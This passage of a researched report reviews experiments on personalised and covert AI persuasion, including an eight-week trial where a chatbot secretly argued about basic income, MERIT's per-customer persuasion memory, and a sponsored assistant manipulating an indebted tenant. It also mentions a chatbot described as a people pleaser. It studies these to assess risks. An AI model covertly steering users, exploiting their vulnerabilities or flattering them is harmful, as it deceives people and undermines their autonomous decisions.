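The researchers first reported that this direct comparison was statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed in September 2026. The facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. With about 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the trial was too small to tell whether the facts gave GPT-4 a large advantage or none.

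### What an 81% rise in odds means

An 81% rise in odds sounds as if the AI nearly doubled its chance of persuading someone. The actual change in probability is much smaller. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. To convert the result, imagine comparing GPT-4 with a human debater many times and leaving out the ties:

1. If the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would come out ahead 50% of the time. Its odds would be 50 ÷ 50, or 1.
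2. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812.
3. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here that is 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%.

GPT-4's chance of coming out ahead therefore rises by 14.4 percentage points. Even the 64.4% figure can mislead, because it excludes ties. If, hypothetically, 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39% of all comparisons and the human about 21%.

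The same rise in odds also produces different changes in probability depending on the starting point.

| Chance before | Chance after odds rise by 81.2% | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 80% | 87.9% | 7.9 |

By the same conversion, GPT-4 would be more persuasive with the six facts than without them about 60% of the time, again leaving out ties. The plausible range is 49% to 69%, where 50% would mean the facts made no difference.

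In a simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with the personal facts moved people 0.36 points further than a human did on the five-point scale. That is about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but it can't be compared with the 0.43 points from Britain, because it measures the advantage of a personalised AI over a person. Part of the difference also arises because, after most of the other debates, participants had moved towards the side they had been told to argue for and away from their opponent's.

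### Messages matched to personality

The other main evidence for a large effect is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. The researchers asked OpenAI's models to write short messages for particular kinds of people, such as one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants rated the messages and completed a personality questionnaire. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

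Most of these tests compared a message that suited the reader with one meant for somebody else. An extravert may prefer the lively advertisement because it appeals to her or because the quiet one puts her off. A chatbot that knew nothing about her would probably write a general advertisement instead.

Only the last experiment made that comparison. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew, based on each person's most distinctive trait. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that amount. For a pair of Nike trainers, personalisation made no clear difference to what people would pay or to how persuasive they found the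 advertisement.

These experiments also measured how people rated messages, rather than whether the messages changed their minds. People can admire an argument for climate action that suits their values without supporting climate action any more than before. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) similarly found that people rated real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the wording fitted their personality. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of a message, a good match between message and person raised the rating but did not clearly change how much money people said they would spend or donate.

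### Comparisons with the same AI

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether targeting changes political opinions. GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues for 8,587 people and tailored some of them to demographic and political details that participants had just entered. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no statistically significant advantage over the rest. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), the researchers suggested that models may not know the opinions of narrow groups well enough to target them. Margetts also noted how persuasive GPT-4's best general message was. If general messages work this well, a campaign without personal data could use AI almost as effectively as one with a large database.

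Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with 3,681 Americans in two experiments, one on immigration and the other on how teachers handle politics in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways:

- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's background, including religion, income, occupation and party
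- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn conversation that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Control groups read or talked about board games. The persuasive versions generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message. The version that encouraged people to find their own reasons was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

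The researchers also gave GPT-4 the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so only a comparison of the two written messages isolates the effect of tailoring. Conversation added nothing to persuasion, which conflicts with the British results, where it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written argument. Argyle and colleagues think longer conversations might have done better, since theirs lasted a few minutes at most.

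Their experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they are evidence against a large advantage from tailoring. But they would probably have missed an advantage of 0.43 points. With the standard deviation of 24 points used earlier, a simple comparison would need around 49,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage that small.

Tailoring may have done so little because GPT-4 changed the presentation of the messages more than their substance. When the researchers had another model reduce each text to its main argument, the arguments in the general and tailored messages overlapped heavily. If the best argument about immigration is much the same for a retired nurse and a young electrician, knowing who is reading will not help much. This fits the finding by Coppock and colleagues that different groups of voters respond to political advertisements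 in similar ways.

### Advice built around someone's life

Two experiments from 2026 used newer models that referred openly to a person's circumstances. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The researchers used real market data without the companies' names and chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order. GPT-5.4 argued for an order the researchers had fixed in advance. For half the participants, it also had a profile that included their age group, occupation, income, household and values, and it had to connect every reply to a fact about their life.

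With the profile, 71 of 120 people (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of 120 (35.0%) without it. People who got the personalised advice were therefore 1.7 times as likely to change their ranking. This is a second case where odds make a result sound larger. The odds of changing were about 2.7 times as high with the profile (71 to 49) as without it (42 to 78), and the ratio was 2.76 in the researchers' statistical model.

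An increase of 24 percentage points is still large, and this time the comparison was with the same AI. However, the profile made almost no difference when participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. The conversation shifted these ratings in favour of the AI's first choice over its last by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it. The ranking may have picked up shifts too small to show in the ratings, because a small change of preference can reverse the order of two companies that someone rates almost equally. Some of the extra changes in ranking also did not bring people closer to the AI's order.

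People noticed the personalisation and said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy or more often right. This gives pessimists a reason to worry, because a company that monitored only its users' trust could miss a change in their decisions. Adapting the AI's speaking style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that personal references could even make an AI less persuasive. They told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city whose experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. For some people, it explained the arguments through their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it also used a warm tone, with praise and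 emojis.

The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Personal references alone and warmth alone each made the effect about 7 points smaller on a scale from 0 to 100. A version with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. People's decisions depended little on which version they talked to. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI.

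Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have diluted the argument. The references added about 21 words of analogy to an answer but nothing new about the flood barrier. After the researchers controlled for the answers' length and readability, the separate effects of personal references and warmth were no longer statistically significant.

### Explaining the conflict

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues found that personalised AI had a clear advantage over human opponents, and Matz and colleagues mostly found that personalised messages had an advantage over messages written for a different sort of person. Neither result measures how much a chatbot gains from having information about its user. Yazan and colleagues point to the same problem in the election trials by Lin and colleagues. Personalisation looked like the most effective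 strategy in three of the experiments, but a fourth, which included a chatbot that did not personalise, found no significant difference.

Critics have offered another explanation, that the political trials gave the AI too little information about people. Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no effect from ten simple demographic facts, and that deeper psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that richer data or better methods might produce an advantage. But they noted that facts such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns actually have.

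If the amount of information were the main problem, the trials that gave the AI more of it should show larger gains. The table includes only comparisons with an AI that lacked the information.

| Trial | What the AI knew | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | Better ratings for a trip, no clear change for trainers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | Less persuasive unless the AI was also warm |
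| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic and political facts | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten demographic and political facts | No clear difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Eleven demographic and political facts | No clear difference |
| Rahman and colleagues | Eight facts about the person's life, and their values | More changed rankings, no clear change in ratings |

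The relevance of the facts to the decision may matter more than their number, which does not explain the pattern well. Someone's age and income affect how much risk they should take with their savings, but an interest in gardening has no bearing on a flood budget. The baker's delivery vans are similarly relevant to her view of the town's charge. But the investment and flood experiments differed in many other respects, and neither team varied only the relevance of the facts.

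A chatbot can also learn about a person from the conversation itself, without any file. If it asks the baker why she opposes the charge, she will mention her vans in her first reply. A stored note about them would then add nothing, and the trial would correctly find no benefit from the file even though the chatbot was using personal information. This may be why the gain in the British conversations was so small. In the conspiracy trials, too, the AI began with the reasons each believer had just given, and the researchers did not compare this with an AI that had never seen those reasons.

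This explanation doesn't fit every result. In the investment experiment, the AI could see each person's original ranking and reasons even without a profile, yet the profile still led more people to change their ranking. The explanation also can't account for why tailoring failed in the trials of single written messages, where readers couldn't reply. The similarity of the arguments is a better explanation for those trials.

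### Simulated people and real histories

Some of the strongest recent evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from simulations. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten leading models try to persuade simulated people, each played by a language model following a written profile. In debates, letting the persuader read the profile raised its persuasion score, which another AI awarded, by an average of 18.24%, or roughly 0.9 points on a nine-point scale.

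The design makes a profile more useful than it would be with a real person, because the simulated person's character comes from the same document that the persuader reads. Any file on a real user leaves out most of what shapes that user's opinions. The researchers compared simulated people with real ones in 50 conversations, but only five volunteers took part, and the scores for the two matched only moderately. The experiment shows that models can use an accurate profile and that inaccurate ones gave them little help, but it provides little evidence of how far real people would change their opinions.

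Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used data closer to a real personal history. The data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any comment that changes it. For each post, their software searched the writer's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average, and summarised whatever seemed relevant. A language model then predicted which comments had changed the writer's mind.

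With one model, the history raised the score from 33% to 47% on a measure that penalises both missed successes and false alarms. The gain was smaller when the model compared one comment that had changed the writer's mind with one that had not. It ranked the successful comment higher 68% of the time with the history and 65% without it. With GPT-4o mini, that figure fell from 64% to 63% when the history was added. The parts of a person's history that helped also varied with the subject, so a fixed list of traits would have missed much of what was useful.

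A persuader could use such predictions to choose between several draft replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model. Park and colleagues only predicted the outcomes of arguments that people had already had, and did not use their software to persuade anyone.

No published trial has used years of a person's real conversations with a chatbot to try to change that person's mind. Those conversations might reveal things that a questionnaire or a ten-minute debate would not, such as which arguments have persuaded the person before, whom they trust, or what they worry about. A chatbot could also use them to decide when to raise a subject, which no trial has tested because researchers choose the moment themselves. In the five-day study at Google DeepMind, the chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, but these covered less than two hours of conversation.

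A direct test would randomly assign participants to three groups and have the same model argue for the same position in each. The model would have the participant's own history in the first group, a stranger's history in the second, and no history in the third. Including a stranger's history would show whether accurate knowledge of the person mattered or whether personal-sounding details were enough. Chatbot companies hold the records, but outside researchers could ask volunteers for access to their accounts, as the Princeton team did for its election audit.

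## Whether influence builds up over weeks of ordinary use

Barnes and Amodei expect AI's influence to come from months or years of contact, but most trials have measured a single conversation of about ten minutes. Sceptics object that such trials overstate the danger by guaranteeing that the conversation takes place. The trials could also understate it, because the chatbot is unfamiliar and participants may give its views less weight than those of one they use every day. A field experiment that Velez and colleagues published in November 2026 addressed both problems.

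### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They asked people who already used a chatbot to bring a summary of their preferences from it, so that the new one would already know something about them. For four weeks, participants used the service for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

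The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week:

- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone without conditions.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
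- In the overt group (632 people), participants used the same chatbot as the control group. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view of basic income.

The hidden instruction was mild. The chatbot had to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or welfare, then explain basic income and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If the baker had asked how to pay her staff in a slow month, the chatbot might have helped with the sums and then said that a basic income would keep her customers spending.

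Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both main parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money. Even so, stealth persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
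|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect of 0.034 SD only just reached statistical significance, and the change of one percentage point did not.

### Why stealth achieved so little

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to the news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances. Immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion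 for 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people whom the argument did reach should have moved about as far as those in the overt group. A short calculation can check this. Among people who answered the final survey, the share who had seen the chatbot argue its assigned side was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group than in the other two groups. Assuming that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw such an argument, the group's average shift must have come entirely from this 51%:

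0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067

The effect on the people reached was therefore about 0.07 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. In terms of Zaller's model, fewer people received the message, and those who did were less likely to accept it.

One likely reason is that the remarks about basic income were short and off-topic. They typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chats. Yet the two models that ran the service could argue the case well: in a separate survey experiment, they shifted people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation about basic income.

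Secrecy alone does not seem to explain the weak result either. In an earlier pilot on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. Its aim was also secret, but the conversation was about the subject itself. The comparison with the basic income experiment is loose because the two used different topics and control groups.

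### Whether the effect grew

Participants answered a question about basic income every week. The difference between the stealth group's answers and the others' stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no upward trend. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening for persuasion. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

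This is weaker evidence against influence building up than eight weeks of contact might suggest. The stealth group averaged 1.2 conversations per person in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Fewer than half the group had any such conversations, and those who did averaged just under three. At 54 words each, that is roughly 150 words of argument in two months. The experiment shows that this cautious kind of stealth persuasion delivers very little argument, but it can't show what fifty or a hundred such remarks would do.

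Influence would also build up less if the effect of each conversation fades. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. People who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others, so this difference is only weak evidence of fading. The pilot gives clearer evidence, because its effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

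Even strong, repeated persuasion can shift someone's views only up to a limit if its effects fade. Suppose someone has one overtly persuasive conversation a month, each conversation adds 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. These figures are close to those from the British trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. The shift would be 9 points after the first conversation, 12.6 after the second and about 14 after the third. It would never pass 15, because 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15. More frequent conversations would raise the limit, but only if each one added as much as the first, which is unlikely once the person has heard the best arguments.

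This calculation supports Barnes's point that a persuader does not need to change anyone permanently. Regular contact could maintain a shift of that size for years, even if the shift stopped growing after a few months.

### What users noticed, and the limits of the trial

Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which might deter a company from doing the same. But their trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not clearly change. The overt conversation raised the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 SD, about twelve times as much as the stealth persuasion did.

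Velez and colleagues give reasons why their result could overstate or understate the effect of real products. It could be too high because they chose an easy subject, paid people to keep chatting and added features that created more openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election. It could be too low because a determined company could instruct the model more forcefully, train it to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month before the stealth persuasion began, and the consent form stated that they might see persuasive material.

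The researchers had planned a second survey a month later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. The trial therefore does not show how long either effect lasted.

### What daily contact does change

Two other trials studied repeated contact without trying to change anyone's politics. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found that daily contact changed how close people felt to the chatbot. Participants also rated it as more competent and useful as the days passed, and neither memory nor a personal questionnaire made these ratings rise faster. They became more willing to take its advice, too.

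By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking other people fell during the week among those whose chatbot had either memory or no personal information, but not among those whose chatbot used the questionnaire. The researchers can only guess why. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of those conversations from that of spending a week answering questions about relationships.

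Memory may have affected how much people revealed. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster when the chatbot had memory, but the people using that version did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A chatbot with memory may therefore learn more about its users than they realise.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal calculations, the researchers made some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers also randomly decided whether people discussed personal matters or British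 policy, and whether the AI could draw on earlier chats.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. People who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and the sadness increased mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest ones. Access to earlier chats mostly made no difference, as in the DeepMind study. The warm versions did not improve people's emotional or social health.

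These results partly support Barnes's account of the companion. People became attached and wanted to continue, even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Attachment is the first step in her argument, but the trial was not designed to test the second, that people adopt the political opinions of an AI they are attached to.

Kirk and colleagues did find that one belief changed. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than people who had talked to the cold ones. In a separate study where people had only one conversation, at the start of the month, the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. Repeated contact may have built up the belief, or one conversation may have shifted it only briefly.

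If the belief did build up, that would not necessarily contradict the result on basic income. An AI that talks as if it had feelings gives people some reason to think about consciousness in every session, whatever the topic, whereas most people in the stealth group saw an argument about basic income a few times at most. A chatbot may therefore have more cumulative influence on beliefs that its ordinary behaviour relates to every day, such as how far to trust AI, than on opinions about a policy it has to bring up.

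### How often people bring up politics

Politics is a very small share of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. On the researchers' own service, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

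Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found a similar share in April and May, when about half a percent of American conversations were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

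Survey results seem to differ from this, with estimates of political use ranging from 8% (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*) to 44% (Verasight, 2026, *Views on AI in elections*).

| Survey, 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green, October | They are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
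| Caucus AI, May | They plan to ask chatbots for political information | 15% of registered voters |
| Verasight, April | They use chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics | About 44% of adults |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions. Someone who once asked a chatbot what a tariff is could count as a user in the last survey but not in the first.

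The surveys are also compatible with Anthropic's figures, because surveys count people and Anthropic counted conversations. Take 100 adults. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Van Green, so this group has 50 users. Suppose each of them has 200 conversations during an election campaign, making 10,000 in total. Very different habits would then produce almost the same share of conversations:

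| | Adults who ask about the election | Election conversations each | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people ask several times | 8 | 6 | 0.48% |
| Many people ask once | 44 | 1 | 0.44% |

A share of half a percent is therefore a poor guide to how many voters a chatbot could influence. Claude's users may also differ from other companies' users, and someone who uses a chatbot all day for work lowers the share by adding many conversations to the total, even if they are no less interested in politics.

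About 5.75% of the American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, eleven times the share for elections. A chatbot with a general political slant would have many more chances to influence users than one trying to promote a candidate.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The average effect on a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each person reached. The table applies this formula to the field experiment's results. The second row assumes that stealth remarks reach every user. The last three rows use the shares of adults from the lowest and highest surveys, and assume that each of those adults has one conversation in which a chatbot openly argues for a position.

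| Situation | Share reached | Effect on each person reached (SD) | Average effect on everyone (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth remarks, as in the experiment | 51% | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| Stealth remarks reach everyone | 100% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 8% have an overt conversation | 8% | 0.36 | 0.029 |
| 44% have an overt conversation | 44% | 0.36 | 0.158 |
| The same 44% a month later, if 40% of the effect remains | 44% | 0.144 | 0.063 |

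Reaching every user with stealth remarks would only double the average effect. If 8% of people each had one overt conversation, the average effect would be nearly as large as that of the eight weeks of stealth remarks. If 44% did, it would be more than four times as large until it began to fade. Total influence therefore depends heavily on whether people choose to discuss politics with a chatbot at length, and on whether it argues for a side when they do. At present, most people who ask about politics seem to get explanations rather than advocacy.

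The calculation treats reach and effect as independent, which they probably are not. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. But several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Voters know least about those races, so a chatbot's answer could easily settle their choice.

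### Companions and daily advisers

The stealth trial failed mainly because the subject seldom came up and the remarks were brief. A companion or a trusted adviser might face neither problem. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily and one in ten use them for emotional support, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports from the same survey that 13% use them for news and 4% for companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general chatbots rather than companion products. People who use AI for company therefore often use the same program for questions about work or the news.

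Emotional conversations seem to deepen reliance. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy, by about 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. A companion could also bring up politics unprompted, as Burtell and Woodside imagined. But one that kept doing so might become tiresome or arouse suspicion, and neither trial tested such a companion.

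Trust might make each of a chatbot's remarks more persuasive. In the field experiment, the stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not. The direction fits the pessimists' argument, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a month of use is a short time to build trust.

People who use an AI as a daily adviser may bring up politics themselves. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting. One evening in September 2026, he spent hours going through his ballot with it, which is more time than any campaign canvasser gets with a voter. He told it which issues mattered to him, and it compared the candidates on them.

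Unlike in an overt persuasion trial, ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. He described it as a people pleaser that goes along with the user's leanings. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned NPR that such answers could leave voters more confident without teaching them much. Long political conversations with today's products may therefore strengthen existing views more often than they change them. A company could alter that by changing the chatbot's instructions, and it would already have the user's attention.

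Outside politics, AI advisers have more chances to influence people, because users ask them directly what to do. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. They also cite evidence that people are less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly, so this trust has limits. Unlike the stealth chatbot, an adviser that steered users towards a sponsor's loan or insurance policy would not need to wait for a chance to do so.

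Such an adviser could also learn which arguments work on each customer. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a car insurance sales system that stores, after each conversation, which appeals succeeded, how much the customer seems to trust it and what concessions each side made. It also generates several possible replies to past messages, has another model judge them, and saves the best one with an explanation of why it should work on that customer. The system uses these notes when the policy next comes up for renewal.

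The stealth chatbot could not improve with practice in this way. MERIT scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with one underlying model and 4.74 with another, higher than systems with simpler kinds of memory. But the customers were 60 invented characters, and language models wrote most of what they said in ten years of conversations. The scores do not show that a real customer would be easier to persuade in the tenth year than in the first.

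## When personal persuasion respects a person's autonomy

Whether a chatbot wrongs the people it talks to depends on how it influences them, not on how many votes it changes. Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of autonomy, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Autonomy requires competence, so that a person can think a choice through and act on it. It also requires authenticity, meaning that he would endorse the values behind the choice as his own if he reflected on them. He doesn't have to reflect every time, so someone who votes out of habit is still autonomous if he could examine the habit and stand by it.

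On this view, a person can change their mind because of someone else's argument without losing any autonomy. Manipulation does threaten autonomy, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. This disagreement matters in practice when an AI assistant knows its user intimately.

Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month in rent and owes $9,000 on his credit cards. He plans his repayments with an AI assistant, so its memory contains both figures. His city will soon vote on a ballot measure that would limit rent increases to 3% a year. His landlord usually raises the rent by 8%, so the limit would cut his next increase from $120 a month to $45 and save him $900 over the year.

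In the fair version, the tenant asks about the measure. The assistant tells him that it is using his rent and debts, and works out how much he would save. It adds that a rent limit may discourage new building, which would matter if he had to move, and asks how he weighs the saving against that risk.

In the unfair version, a group campaigning for the measure has paid the company that runs the assistant. One night the tenant asks for help because he can't cover a card payment due the next morning. The assistant brings up the measure unprompted, tells him that people with debts like his lose their homes when rents rise, and does not mention new building or the campaign's payment.

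### Influence that stays hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits their vulnerabilities. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. They give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. The unfair assistant uses the tenant's debt in much the same way. He doesn't know that a campaign is behind the remark or that his missed payment prompted it, so he can't take either into account when he decides. The fair assistant also uses his debts, but it tells him so.

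Susser and colleagues doubt that a simple disclosure notice would be enough to remedy this. The tenant would have to know who was trying to influence him, by what method and why, and an "AI-generated" label gives none of that information.

Some manipulation is visible, however. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as common examples, which the target can hardly fail to notice. If the assistant told the tenant that voting no would let down every struggling family in his building, nothing would be hidden, yet most people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. That seems strained, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening.

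Other philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, pressure or both. On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The unfair assistant manipulates the tenant in this sense if its warning exaggerates his risk of losing his home, whether or not he knows who paid for it. If he is close to eviction, the same warning might be fair. On the pressure view, the guilt trip is manipulative because it makes him feel bad about voting no without giving him a reason to vote yes.

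### Influence indifferent to good reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) looks at why the influencer chose a method. Persuasion at its best shows people the reasons they have for doing something. Manipulators choose whatever works, regardless of whether it reveals those reasons. Klenk borrows an example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that arguments will win the election. He thinks she is still manipulating them, because she would switch to something else if it worked better.

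By this standard, two assistants could send the tenant the same words and only one would be manipulating him. One mentions the $900 because it bears on his decision, while the other mentions it because tests showed that people in debt respond to sums of money. The second assistant would have mentioned a rumour about his landlord if rumours had tested better. Neither the tenant nor an auditor could tell which assistant was which by reading the transcript alone. The auditor would have to know how the company had trained and instructed each system.

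Klenk's account also covers unintended manipulation by software, which Susser and colleagues' definition excludes because it requires intent. An assistant trained on customers' ratings, for example, might learn to frighten people in debt without anyone at the company planning it. Klenk looks instead at the function the influence serves, so a system built to get a result by any means can be manipulative whatever its makers intended. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model that chose whichever draft it predicted would change the person's mind. This fits Klenk's description closely, even though the conversations consisted largely of facts.

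The drawback is that the account may be too broad. Companies train most chatbots partly to please their users, and Klenk admits that avoiding an overly broad label for generative AI remains a key challenge. He suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For the tenant's assistant, that could mean running his question again without the campaign's instructions and comparing the answers.

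### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm caused by how an AI persuades from harm caused by what happens afterwards. It defines rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken a person's decision-making. Either can turn out well or badly, as the table shows for a tenant who votes for a measure that passes.

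| | The measure helps him | The measure hurts him |
|---|---|---|
| Fair version | He weighed the reasons and saves $900 | He weighed the reasons, but his landlord sells the building, which nobody foresaw |
| Unfair version | He voted out of panic and saves $900 | He voted out of panic, and his landlord sells the building |

The unfair assistant harms the tenant by the way it persuades him, even when he ends up $900 better off. Susser and colleagues take the same view of well-meant manipulation. If someone secretly steered a man into eating better and working harder, he would be healthier and perhaps richer, but he would no longer understand why he acted as he did.

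*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision seems to support her autonomy overall, though it would have been better to help her honestly. Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation always counts against an action, but that a strong enough reason can outweigh it. A company's wish to win more votes for its client is not a strong enough reason.

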